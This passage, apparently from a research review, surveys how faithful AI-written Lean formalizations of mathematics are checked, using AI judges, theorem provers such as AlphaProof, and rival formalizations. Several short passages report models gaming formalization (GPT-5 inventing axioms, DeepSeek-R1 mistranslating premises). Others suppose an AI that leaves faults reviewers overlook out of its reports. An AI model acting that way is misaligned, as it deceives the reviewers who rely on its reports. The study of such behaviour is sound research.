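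OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the best judge, agreeing with the labels on 86 percent of definitions and 80 percent of other statements. Its prompt contained worked examples from *MathAtlas*, which probably helped. CriticLean, a model trained to criticise Lean translations, agreed on 80 percent of definitions and 75 percent of other statements. It had scored 83 and 86 percent on two benchmarks of easier mathematics. A smaller version of CriticLean scored 56 percent on other statements, not much better than guessing.

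Patel and colleagues still used the larger CriticLean model to grade AI translations of the whole collection, because GPT-5.2 was expensive and proprietary. CriticLean judged that the best translator produced a correct Lean version of 9.8 percent of the statements. Such a low score is very uncertain because the judge is wrong about a quarter of the time.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) notes that researchers can correct a judge's overall score if they know how often it passes faithful and unfaithful translations. Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of faithful translations, 30 percent of unfaithful ones, and 60 percent of all translations. If p is the true share of faithful translations, then 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.6, so p is 50 percent. This improves the estimate for the whole set but does not show which translations the judge got wrong. The judge's error rates can also change, since judges trained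 on the output of older AI models become less accurate on the output of newer ones.

### Unfaithful statements that judges pass

Overall agreement can make a judge look much better than it is. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) studied a system in which one language model writes a formalization and several AI judges check it. The judges check whether each symbol has a basis in the source or a library, whether each formal statement matches its sentence, whether the formalization covers every claim, and whether the conclusion follows. The first model then revises the parts that fail, up to five times. A separate judge that takes no part in the revisions rates how faithful the whole output is.

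Human annotators labelled samples of 25 problems from each of four datasets without seeing the judges' verdicts. The overall fidelity judge compared with them as follows:

| Dataset | Agreement with people | Faithful outputs rejected | Unfaithful outputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics) | 88.7% | 2.9% | 72.1% |
| miniF2F (competition mathematics) | 97.6% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
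| e-SNLI (everyday inferences) | 70.2% | 16.4% | 39.2% |
| ProntoQA (artificial logic puzzles) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On ProofNet, the judge agreed with people almost 89 percent of the time but passed nearly three quarters of the unfaithful outputs. The three ProofNet figures together imply that about 12 percent of the outputs were unfaithful, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with people about 88 percent of the time. Keeping only the outputs the judge passed would have reduced the unfaithful share from about 12 percent to about 9 percent.

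These estimates are rough. The researchers deliberately included many problems on which judges disagreed, then weighted the results to compensate. The judge that compares individual statements with their sentences caught about 27 percent of unfaithful outputs on ProofNet with the weights, but 54 percent of meaning errors without them. The researchers also finished the overall judge's instructions after measuring its agreement, which may have inflated the measured agreement.

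A typical error by the AI judges was to overlook an added premise that common sense would accept but the source did not contain. In one everyday inference, a revision added the premise that some individual was human, and the judge responsible for individual statements did not object. The mathematical equivalent would be an extra condition that many authors take for granted. A judge familiar with human conventions could find such an addition harder to notice, because it looks like something the author would have written.

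Adding judges helps little if they miss the same errors. In Xu and colleagues' study, the judge that checked whether every claim was present missed 92 percent of the unfaithful outputs that the statement judge had missed. Removing the statement judge still let more errors through. Wrong outputs that passed the remaining checks rose from 9 to 15 percent of all ProofNet problems, and from 11 to 28 percent on the everyday inferences.

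Judges from different companies may complement each other better. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization (2026)* counts a translation as faithful only if OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both pass it. A Lean expert reviewed 138 translations that had passed both and rated only three below the threshold for faithfulness. This is good evidence that translations the pair approves are usually faithful, but the expert did not review the rejected translations, so it is unclear how many of those were faithful too.

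An AI judge's rejections can be unreliable too. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model judged 84.5 percent of a set of labelled statements correctly. On 143 graduate-level statements, however, it flagged 78 as unfaithful and was right about only 40 of them. An expert who followed up every warning would have had to check 38 false alarms.

False alarms from an AI judge matter less when people review each warning, and the judge can also find mistakes that people miss. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, AI audits found 11 formalization mistakes that had passed human review, and people then checked and corrected them. An AI judge can therefore be useful as a second check, even if its approval alone is not enough to certify a statement.

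### Correct verdicts and incomplete diagnoses

In the October 2026 study *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, judges must locate each defect as well as give a verdict. Four graduate-level experts spent about eight person-months annotating 460 pairs of informal and Lean statements phrase by phrase, including 122 pairs from MA-Align.

The best of eight AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, judged whether statements were faithful with 93.1 percent accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every defect in only 34.3 percent of the unfaithful statements, and in 4.5 percent of those with two or more defects. The scoring required a separate match for each defect. When one broad prediction could count for several defects, these figures rose only to 39.2 and 9.8 percent.

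A formalizer who corrected only the defects that Astra reported would therefore often still have an unfaithful statement. Even after three attempts at the same statement, the eight models missed 64 percent of the defects on average. Most of the missed defects were in passages that the models had never matched to any code, so the main difficulty was finding the relevant passage rather than judging it.

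The labels are also limited because experts make mistakes. For example, a linear algebra textbook uses F to mean either the real or the complex numbers, but the original ProofNet dataset contained a Lean version of one of its theorems that covered only the complex numbers. Experts who revised the dataset later judged this unfaithful because the book defines F before it states the theorem.

### What context adds

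Supplying the surrounding text does not always improve a translation. Patel and colleagues tested translators, not judges, by giving them the passage that came before each definition. In their results table, the best model's share of correct translations fell from 16.7 to 15.2 percent. (Their text reports a larger fall, from 20.3 to 17.4 percent.) The table also shows that fewer translations compiled, while the share of compiling translations that the judge considered faithful hardly changed, from 58.5 to 58.9 percent. The extra text therefore seems to have led to more invalid Lean code rather than more misunderstandings.

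*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* tests how context affects judges. The researchers removed the surrounding text and stated assumptions from 146 items. This made 85 of them undecidable, meaning that reasonable readings led to opposite verdicts. The other 61 still had a definite answer. Judges could answer "undecidable" but were not told which items called for it.

Astra correctly classified 28.2 percent of the undecidable items as undecidable, and classified 46.3 percent as unfaithful and 25.5 percent as faithful. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 correctly classified 2.4 percent.

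The researchers then wrote two versions of each of the 85 items, supplying the missing information so that the Lean statement was faithful in one and unfaithful in the other. Astra gave the correct verdict on both versions for 96.9 percent of the items. For 52 of the 85, it could apply either reading, judging both versions correctly every time, but it failed to detect when the information was missing and never answered "undecidable".

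One of these items is Euclid's theorem that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles. The Lean version covers every triangle with at least two equal sides, including equilateral triangles. This is faithful if "isosceles" is defined that way, which is one common convention. Euclid's definition requires exactly two equal sides, so under it the Lean version covers more triangles than the source. Without a stated definition, Astra called the Lean version faithful in all three attempts. The mistake is harmless for anyone who only wants the theorem, because the broader version implies Euclid's.

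Astra did better on an exercise about matrices. The exercise says that if an n × n matrix N has zeros on and below its diagonal, then Nⁿ = 0. The Lean version assumes real entries, while the textbook allows entries from any commutative ring, a much more general kind of number system. A proof for real matrices would cover only part of the exercise. Without the textbook's convention, Astra correctly answered "undecidable" all three times.

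### Convention and aims

None of these results separates knowledge of a field's conventions from knowledge of a particular person's aims. The test with missing context comes closest, but it withholds only definitions, notation and assumptions, so it does not test whether models can work out what an author wanted. For example, one sentence can tell a judge which definition of "isosceles" applies without explaining why the author was interested in triangles. The test does show that current models can follow a convention once they have it, but are poor at noticing when they lack one.

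MA-Align and the study by Xu and colleagues give even less information on this point, because they label each item only "faithful" or "unfaithful" and don't distinguish between kinds of mistake. Their mathematical items also come from textbooks, exercises and competitions. Authors and editors have usually checked such questions, and the wording rarely departs from what the author wanted to know.

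Aletheia's 50 misreadings include both kinds of case, but Feng and colleagues do not say how many there were of each. Rerunning the system with the definitions from Bloom's site could give an estimate. Misreadings that disappeared would have been matters of convention, and the rest would need other evidence, such as a correction to the source.

Comparing judges with different training would also help. Every judge in these studies learned from general human writing, so a correct verdict could come from knowledge of mathematics, conventions or people. If a model trained only on mathematical texts did equally well on the same items, those items would not require broad knowledge of people.

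To test whether an AI judge can identify an author's aims, researchers need questions like Erdős problem 75, where the wording is clear and follows every convention but is not what the author meant. They could show the judge the flawed wording with and without Erdős's other papers and see whether the papers change its verdict. Even if they do, the judge might only be comparing one text with another, as a careful editor could without any theory of what Erdős was thinking.

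## What a theorem prover can detect with no information about people

A theorem prover can look for faults in a Lean statement without reading the English source or knowing who asked the question, whereas an AI judge has to read both the statement and its source to compare them. The prover can try to prove the statement, disprove it, or derive a contradiction from its conditions. If one of these is much easier than it should be, the statement is probably a misformalization.

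Lean can check any proof the prover finds, so people can accept a reported contradiction even from an AI they do not trust. They have less reason to believe a report of no faults, because it comes with no proof to check. An AI that had learned which mistakes reviewers overlook could leave those out of its report. Kumar and Garrabrant's case for avoiding human models therefore applies to a report of no faults but not to a proven contradiction.

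### Contradictory conditions

A prover can easily refute the faulty definition of a polynomial with only odd coefficients from *Formal Conjectures*. No polynomial can satisfy it, because the coefficients above the degree are all 0, which is even.

If "every polynomial with only odd coefficients" is formalized so that no polynomial qualifies, any claim about such polynomials has a short proof. Lean would accept a proof that all of them have a real root, and also a proof that none of them do. Such statements are vacuous, meaning they hold only because nothing can meet their conditions. To test for this, a prover can replace a statement's conclusion with "0 = 1" and try to prove the result. If it succeeds, the conditions contradict each other.

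Mathematicians sometimes use contradictory conditions on purpose. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem assumes that the equation has a solution, constructs a curve from it, and shows that the curve cannot exist. Lemmas about that curve are vacuous, but the proof depends on them. In the statement of a listed problem, though, a contradiction that a prover finds quickly is almost certainly a mistake.

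### A trivial version of Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading Lean version for even numbers n from 6 upwards, with odd primes p and q:

- Faithful version: p + q = n
- Misleading version: (p + q) − n = 0

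The equations p + q = n and p + q - n = 0 are equivalent for integers. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so the second equation holds whenever p + q is at most n. Since 3 + 3 = 6, p = q = 3 satisfies it for every even n from 6 upwards.

Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the statement is true as written. Karazoupis then compared 3 + 3 with n for 999,998 even numbers. The sum equaled n only when n was 6.

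A prover could find this proof almost at once. Goldbach's conjecture has been unproved since 1742, so such an easy proof is a strong sign that the formal statement is wrong.

Testing the statement for particular values of n would not reveal the fault. At n = 20, for example, the misleading and faithful versions are both true, because 3 + 17 = 20. A tester has to examine the equation inside the statement and try numbers that should not satisfy it, such as p = q = 3 with n = 20.

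### Test lemmas and known cases

A test lemma is a small claim that people already know should be true of a definition. If a prover disproves it, the definition is wrong.

Good tests include both examples that meet the definition and examples that do not. The polynomial x + 1 has only odd coefficients, but the faulty definition excludes it, so testing that x + 1 qualifies would expose the fault. Testing that x + 2 does not qualify would miss it, because the definition excludes every polynomial. The misleading Goldbach equation accepts too much. For n = 20 it correctly allows 3 and 17, so the fault would appear only in a test that it rejects a wrong pair, such as 3 and 3.

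A definition can also be too strict without excluding everything. An early version of *Formal Conjectures* defined polynomial growth for groups, which are sets with an operation similar to addition or multiplication. A group has polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, the number of elements made by combining at most n generators is at most C·nᵈ for every n ≥ 1. The Lean definition also required this at n = 0, where the number of elements is 1 because the identity element needs no generators. But C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0, and d = 0 makes the bound a constant, so only finite groups could qualify. A test that the integers have polynomial growth under addition would have failed.

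The collection contains 2,144 test statements and 608 statements that develop the basic theory of new definitions. Together, these supporting statements make up 36 percent of the collection, and about 98 percent of them have formal proofs. There are about four supporting statements for each research problem or result from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), but only about one for every four from the Erdős problems. This may be partly because many Erdős problems need few new definitions.

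Known cases of a conjecture can also help test its formal statement. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The conjecture is that one with 4k rows exists for every positive whole number k. *Formal Conjectures* suggests stating the general conjecture alongside the known cases, which go up to k = 166. If a theorem prover disproved one of those cases, that would point to an error in the Lean definition. People have to supply the list of known cases, but the list contains no information about people.

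Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, translate 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean. Before AlphaProof Nexus could attempt a conjecture, it had to prove that each formal definition gave the first few terms listed in the encyclopedia. This catches many mistakes, but different sequences can start the same way. Both the powers of two and the greatest number of regions made by joining points on a circle start with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, but the next term is 32 for the first and 31 for the second.

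Some mistakes probably got past these tests. In August 2026, a member of the encyclopedia's mailing list reported that an AI's disproof of a conjecture in entry A379240 was wrong because the AI had confused two sequences. Adamczewski (2026), in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, replied that misformalization was a known risk and that the statements came unchanged from the set of 492. The lack of misformalizations among the 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus proved is only weak evidence that the tests work, because Tsoukalas and colleagues describe those 44 as having passed a manual review.

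### AlphaProof as an auditor

*Formal Conjectures* runs Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof on new submissions before reviewers accept them. AlphaProof and other provers also regularly try to prove and disprove statements already in the collection. People inspect the results, which mostly reveal misformalizations.

One of these was in a draft of Erdős problem 918. The draft asked whether some graph with ℵ₂ points needs ℵ₂ colours, although every part with ℵ₁ points needs exactly ℵ₀. (These are the three smallest infinite sizes, and ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers.) AlphaProof found a trivial solution. A short argument shows why one exists:

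1. Suppose there is such a graph. Take any part with ℵ₁ points and colour it with ℵ₀ colours.
2. There are more points than ℵ₀ colours can cover if each colour appears on at most ℵ₀ points, so some colour appears on ℵ₁ points.
3. No lines join points of the same colour, so those ℵ₁ points form a part that needs only one colour. This contradicts the requirement that it needs exactly ℵ₀.

The corrected version says "at most ℵ₀". The error came from the source, so a checker that compared the draft with the source would have missed it. AlphaProof exposed the error without information about Erdős or what he wanted to know.

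AlphaProof is fairly close to a checker without human models, though people influenced its training in several ways. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe three stages:

1. AlphaProof learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of public code and mathematical text.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib.
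3. It practised on about 80 million Lean statements, which a version of Gemini had translated from about 1 million problems in ordinary language.

In the third stage, a scheduling program randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean checked the result. People did not rate the proofs, so training did not reward AlphaProof for learning what people would approve of. Many of the translations were unfaithful. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the translator got 60 percent right on the first attempt. The unfaithful translations did little harm to the training because they were still valid exercises.

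When AlphaProof works on a statement, it receives only the current assumptions and goals in Lean, not the original question, so it cannot directly check whether the two match. Its training does include some information about people, through programmers' comments in public code and the choice of problems that people thought worth asking. That training probably provides a lot of information about notation and some field conventions, but very little about what a reviewer would overlook.

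AlphaProof Nexus is much further from a science-only AI because it relies on Gemini, which learned from general human writing. It is also much stronger. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave AlphaProof alone about 64 hours on one of Google's AI chips for each of the nine Erdős problems that the full system had solved, and it solved none of them. Gemini, using Lean but not AlphaProof, solved all nine. For now, a general model seems necessary to find faults that take a difficult proof to expose. People can still check those proofs in Lean, so Gemini's information about people does not make a reported fault less reliable.

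### How many faults provers find

Published counts of the misformalizations that provers detect are scarce. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that AlphaProof Nexus found "several", including the wrong meanings of "density" in Erdős problems 125 and 741. *Formal Conjectures* does not break down its 291 corrected errors by how they were found.

Wrong statements are often easy to refute. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of the problems AlphaProof attempted required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. Hubert and colleagues also report that AlphaProof often resolved incorrect translations quickly during training, though some were interesting problems in their own right.

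The results were less favourable in the audit of 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures*. Four of the statements were impossible to prove as written, but AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 in ten runs at each of two search budgets. Earlier runs may already have removed the errors easiest to find, so this result does not mean that AlphaProof generally misses errors.

Even a perfect prover would have missed most of the 14 unfaithful statements in that audit. It might have disproved the four impossible ones and found trivial proofs of at most two others. Those trivial proofs might not have looked suspicious, because many statements in the sample were supposed to be easy.

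### From "trivial" to "wrong"

A prover can show that a formal statement has a short proof. Concluding from this that the statement does not match its question requires assuming that the asker posed a question whose answer was not obvious to people who knew the subject.

A single label can supply most of this information. *Formal Conjectures* gives every statement a category, such as "research open", "research solved", "textbook" or "test". The label "research open" means that specialists had not settled the question, but it contains no information about what they believe, what they would approve of, or which mistakes they overlook.

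The suspicion can still be wrong. One of the open questions that AlphaProof Nexus solved concerns the van der Waerden number W(k). This is the smallest N for which any colouring of the numbers from 1 to N in red and blue must include k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. The question, from 1981, is whether the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit. The proof takes only a few steps:

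1. Colour the numbers below W(k) so that no k equally spaced numbers have the same colour.
2. Add k more numbers one at a time. Colour each one red unless that would complete k + 1 equally spaced red numbers, in which case colour it blue.
3. This can fail at a number m only if k equally spaced red numbers and k equally spaced blue numbers both lead up to m. Let their spacings be r and b.
4. Each of these sequences must include a newly added number, so r and b are both less than k. The number m − rb then belongs to both sequences and would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible.

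So W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k, and the gap between them grows without limit. The Lean statement matched the question, which had a short answer that people had missed. As AI systems solve more open problems, a short proof will become weaker evidence of a misformalization. Experts working with Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore compared the Lean statement with the original conjecture after each of the nine solutions.

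### Faults without a clear repair

Showing that a statement is wrong does not determine what should replace it. The odd-coefficient definition has at least two natural repairs. One requires every coefficient up to the degree to be odd, and the other requires every nonzero coefficient to be odd. Only the second allows x² + 1, whose coefficient of x is 0. *Formal Conjectures* uses the first. Both versions are consistent and have examples, so a prover gives no grounds for choosing between them.

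Problem 741 was harder to repair because its answer depends on which meaning of "density" is used. The researchers relied on Bloom, not the prover, to suggest which meaning to try next. A prover could list possible repairs and discard the contradictory or trivial ones, but more than one might remain.

### Difficult but wrong statements

A prover cannot detect a misformalization that is consistent, has no easy proof or disproof, and agrees with the known cases. Suppose someone asks whether there are infinitely many odd numbers n for which n² − 2 is prime, and the Lean version uses "prime numbers n" instead of "odd numbers n". Both versions look like reasonable questions in number theory. The cases n = 3, 5 and 7 fit either version, since they give the primes 7, 23 and 47. No finite list of cases can refute a claim that there are infinitely many examples.

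A proof of the Lean version would still show that the answer to the original question is yes, because every prime above 2 is odd. A disproof would not settle the question, since there could be infinitely many odd examples but only finitely many prime ones. If the Lean version instead said "odd" where the question said "prime", a proof would establish less than the asker wanted.

The two versions differ at 9, because 9 is odd but not prime and 9² − 2 = 79 is prime. If a prover has only the version with "prime numbers n", nothing would lead it to test 9.

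## Comparing rival formalizations

Comparing two translations of the same question can suggest a test that a prover would otherwise miss. If one translator wrote "prime numbers n" and another wrote "odd numbers n", a program could compare the two statements and find numbers that only one of them covers, such as 9. It could then ask the person who posed the question whether 9 should count.

### From two statements to one question

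The method has five steps:

1. Two or more translators, who may be people or AI systems, write formal statements of the same question.
2. A prover tries to prove that each statement implies the other.
3. If it fails, a program looks for a separating case, a concrete example on which the statements give different verdicts.
4. Someone who knows what the question means says which verdict is right.
5. The program drops any statement that gave the wrong verdict and compares the rest.

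In the example about primes, both statements claim that there are infinitely many numbers of some kind, so no single number makes one true and the other false. The program therefore has to compare the conditions inside them. If the person says that 9 should count, the version with "prime numbers n" is wrong.

"Density" has three readings in Erdős problem 741, and the program could find out which one the asker means without making them read any Lean. It could first ask whether the numbers that begin with the digit 1 have positive density. If the asker says no, they mean natural density. If they say yes, the program asks the same question about a set whose share of the numbers up to N repeatedly rises to one half and falls back towards zero. A yes then means upper density, and a no means lower density.

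The main attraction of comparing rival formalizations is that people can judge separating cases, the examples on which the rivals differ, instead of reading formal statements. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) starts from the observation that people usually understand examples more easily than formal specifications. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) argues instead that users must check the specification itself, written in a formal language that resembles English, because only they know their intent. Reading the whole statement is harder, but it can reveal a fault that all the rivals share, which separating cases cannot do because they exist only where the rivals differ.

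Most tests of the method so far concern software. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about inserting an element into a list. Two plausible formalizations differ only if the inserted element is "null", Java's marker for a missing value, so the paper's system asks about that case. In the experiments, a program that had the correct formalization answered in place of a user, so the results don't show how reliably people answer.

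*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applied a similar method to 64 requirements for a dialysis machine, with five formalizations of each. The formalizations conflicted for 12 requirements, and a solver produced a concrete machine state for each conflict. After a round of clarification based on those states, all the formalizations of each requirement agreed. The new wording was evidently clearer, but agreement alone does not show that the wording matched what the machine's designers wanted.

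### Translators and adversaries

A formal statement is more likely to match its question if independent translators agree on it, or if an adversary, an AI system rewarded for exposing faults in the statement, fails to find any. The adversary can look specifically for likely mistakes, such as omitting a condition or mishandling the case n = 0, whereas a second translator might avoid them only by chance. But finding no faults is little evidence if the adversary isn't capable enough to find them or has the same misconceptions as the translator.

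If the adversary is rewarded for any formal statement that conflicts with the original, it can write one about something unrelated. If it is rewarded whenever a person accepts its criticism, it has an incentive to model what persuades that person, which is the kind of human modeling that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid. It is safer to have Lean confirm that the two statements differ on a case, and then to show the person only that case, without the adversary's arguments.

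Comparison can also expose a prover that changes the problem. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) examined whether AI models distort a formalization to make a proof easier. This was rare when a model wrote the formalization and the proof together. When formalization and proof were separate stages, GPT-5 invented axioms in the proof stage, which a comparison with the formalization stage revealed. DeepSeek-R1 instead mistranslated premises during formalization. Comparing the stages doesn't reveal this error, because the proof stage starts from the mistranslated premises.

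### When equivalence is too easy to prove

The way logic defines implication complicates the second step of the method. "P implies Q" is true whenever Q is true, even if P is about something else, so any two theorems with known proofs can be proved equivalent. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* that Lean can now prove that 1 + 1 = 2 if and only if Fermat's Last Theorem holds. Each direction of the proof establishes its conclusion directly, without using the assumption.

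Two bad translations could appear to confirm each other if both are easy to prove. Suppose one translator writes a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which 3 + 3 satisfies, and another writes a vacuous statement. A prover would report that they are equivalent because each has a short proof. The danger is smaller while both statements are unproved, because the prover has to find a real connection between them. It is therefore better to compare rival translations before trying to prove them, and to distrust an equivalence when either one has an easy proof of its own.

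One response is to restrict the proofs that count. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called BEq, short for Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence. To check whether Q implies P, BEq assumes Q in Lean and looks for a short proof of P that uses it. It first searches for a fact that finishes the proof at once. If that fails, a language model makes several attempts using only 11 of Lean's proof commands. BEq accepts a pair if it finds proofs in both directions.

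One formal statement might describe a group with an even number of elements, and another a group whose number of elements leaves remainder 0 on division by 2. BEq can convert each description into the other. Experts labelled 200 pairs of statements and judged 70 equivalent. BEq accepted 51 of those 70 and none of the other 130. It misses many equivalent pairs because it fails to complete longer proofs.

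*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced BEq+, a version of BEq that uses a fixed sequence of proof strategies instead of a language model. This limits the search but does not fully solve the problem, because BEq+ can still prove an easy theorem without using the other theorem as an assumption. Yu and colleagues tested it on 50 pairs of unrelated theorems, such as n · 1 = n for numbers and s = s for strings of text, and it accepted 94 to 96 percent of them. *AIProver* (2026) notes that BEq+ can also accept a special case of an easy theorem as equivalent to the whole theorem.

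With a better prover, BEq+ accepts more pairs that people had labelled as not equivalent. Of 2,236 such pairs, it accepted 2 with its usual search, 4 with a stronger search program and 16 with a language model.

Two methods from October 2026 therefore restrict what counts as equivalence rather than how hard the prover searches. Yu and colleagues match up the variables of the two statements, then compare conditions with conditions and conclusions with conclusions. Their program accepted none of the 50 unrelated pairs. It reports "inconclusive" when it can neither establish nor rule out a match, so a failed search does not count as a difference. But the rule is so strict that "if P then Q" and "if not Q then not P" don't match, although mathematicians treat them as the same claim. Of 787 pairs that an audit had judged equivalent, the program called about 32 percent inequivalent.

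*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) requires a chain of small steps from each statement to the other. A step may rearrange the logic, rewrite an expression using an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library, change variables, or weaken the statement. The program then checks whether the finished proof uses the assumption. On a benchmark, it accepted none of the 832 pairs labelled as not equivalent, while BEq+ accepted 8. Of the equivalent pairs, SemantEq accepted 51 percent and BEq+ accepted 49 percent.

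Li and colleagues also asked a language model to write proofs for 104 further pairs that were not equivalent. With two of the four prompts, it produced valid proofs in both directions for over 40 percent of them. An audit of the proofs rejected all of these pairs. That result is weaker than it sounds, because people had reclassified most of the pairs as non-equivalent when they reviewed them after the programs failed to accept them.

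These methods were designed to compare a new translation with a trusted one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a translation will pass if it copies a mistake from the trusted version. With rival formalizations, nobody yet knows which version to trust, so even a perfect equivalence test would show only that the translators agree.

### The Faithfulness Gap study

*The Faithfulness Gap* tries to do without a trusted formal statement. It compares a candidate with many small test claims, or "probes", derived from the original prose:

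1. A program alters the prose in a known way, for instance by swapping two quantifiers or deleting a condition.
2. A language model writes probes that should follow from the original but not from the altered version, or the reverse.
3. Another model translates the probes into Lean.
4. A prover checks which probes the candidate implies, with up to 30 seconds for each.
5. The program compares the results with those expected for a faithful statement.

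The alterations make the method adversarial because each set of probes targets a particular kind of mistake. The researchers tested it on a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of prose and Lean statements, in which fixed rules introduced the errors. With false alarms limited to about 3 percent, the method detected 89.6 percent of the unfaithful statements, compared with 63.3 percent for an AI judge that read the prose and the Lean code. The method also agreed with experts more often than the AI judge did on 384 AI-written translations.

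However, the study's standard of fidelity is provable equivalence, so it has the same problem with known theorems. One of its examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set, such as a closed interval, reaches a maximum. The correct version says that some point x has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. An unfaithful version says that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivial because x can equal y. Both are theorems, so they are provably equivalent. A perfect prover would get the same results for both on every probe, so the method can tell them apart only if its prover runs out of time.

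The method is more reliable when a mistake makes a true theorem false. For example, if a candidate omits "closed" from the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval is uniformly continuous, the function 1/x between 0 and 1 is a counterexample. The study reports detection rates by type of mistake, not by whether the altered statement was still true, so it is unclear how many of the detected mistakes made the theorem false.

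The study presents another example as a difference of convention that its probes cannot detect. The source statement is that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. In other words, if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same element. The Lean version makes this claim for monoids, which are like groups but need not have inverses.

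But this is a substantive error, because the monoid version is false. For example, the map that sends each pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b, with addition as the operation, sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Testing a case like this would have exposed the mistake, but none of the probes did. The study recommends using the method to decide which statements experts should look at first, not to replace the experts.

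### What agreement is worth

Agreement between translators is useful only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two translators each misformalize 10 percent of questions independently, and that when both are wrong, their statements match one time in ten. Both are then wrong on 1 percent of questions, and they produce the same wrong statement on 0.1 percent.

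Now suppose that each translator still errs on 10 percent of questions, but half of those errors come from a misreading they share. Both then write the same wrong statement on 5 percent of questions. Their other errors remain independent.

| Of 10,000 questions | Independent errors | Shared misreading in 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,100 | 8,526 |
| Both wrong in the same way | 10 | 503 |
| Translators disagree | 1,890 | 971 |
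| Share of agreements that are wrong | 0.1% | 5.6% |

With the shared misreading, just under 6 percent of agreements are wrong, nearly 50 times as many as before. The translators also agree more often, on 90 percent of questions instead of 81 percent, so someone who looked only at the agreement rate would think the translations had improved. Adding a third translator with the same misreading would slightly raise the share of wrong agreements, to 5.8 percent, because the third translator's independent errors would turn some correct agreements into disagreements.

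Shared errors are common. *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) describes an early consensus method that groups an AI's translations by proved equivalence and favours the largest group. On the list-position task from Dai and colleagues, this method would choose the wrong formula, because the most common wrong version appeared in 8 of 30 attempts and the correct one in 5. In *Safe Autoformalization*, experts judged 20 security rules, and choosing the largest group gave an unsafe formula for 5 of them.

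Dai and colleagues also measured how often two wrong formalizations by the same AI model are equivalent. They found a rate of about 25 percent on one set of programming tasks and 10 percent on a harder set. To reduce it, they had the model write each specification in two artificial languages designed to keep it from simply reusing the same structure. The rates fell to 22 and 6 percent. However, the languages were built from the same first attempts, and most of the wrong specifications that passed came from tasks where no first attempt had been right.

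Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84 percent, below the best single model's 91 percent. For forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. None of these studies tested formalization, but their results are a reason to doubt that two AI translators will misread questions independently.

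For checking fidelity, two translators are independent only if one misreading a question makes the other no more likely to misread it in the same way. Using separate runs, or even separate companies, is not enough, because the translators can still share a source or a convention. Two excellent translators who both work from Erdős's 1995 wording of problem 75 will agree on the wrong question, which a translator working from his 1982 paper will avoid. Translators can also share a habit such as always taking "density" to mean natural density.

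*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that runs four checks, varying both the model and the procedure. Two checks compare the Lean code directly with the original prose. The other two translate the code back into prose without seeing the original, then compare the two texts. This variation should catch more of the careless readings, but all four checks rely on the same informal statement, so a fault in that statement would go undetected.

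Researchers could estimate the remaining risk by giving translators questions whose authors have confirmed what they meant, then counting how often the translators make the same mistake. This would tell them more than counting how often the translators agree.

### Which steps a science-only AI could do

Writing rival formalizations from scratch requires reading the question, so a science-only AI would need a person or another system to do it. But the AI could produce rivals by altering an existing Lean statement, for example by deleting a condition, swapping two quantifiers or replacing "prime" with "odd". It could then find a case that distinguishes each new version from the original. A person would judge these cases, and the AI would never see the original question.

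Comparing rival formalizations could work for simple mistakes, but the number of rivals grows quickly. A statement with 20 places to change and three alternatives for each has 60 versions with one change and another 1,710 with two. One answer can eliminate many of them at once, but some repairs are too specific to guess. For example, small random changes are unlikely to produce the missing upper bound in Erdős problem 728.

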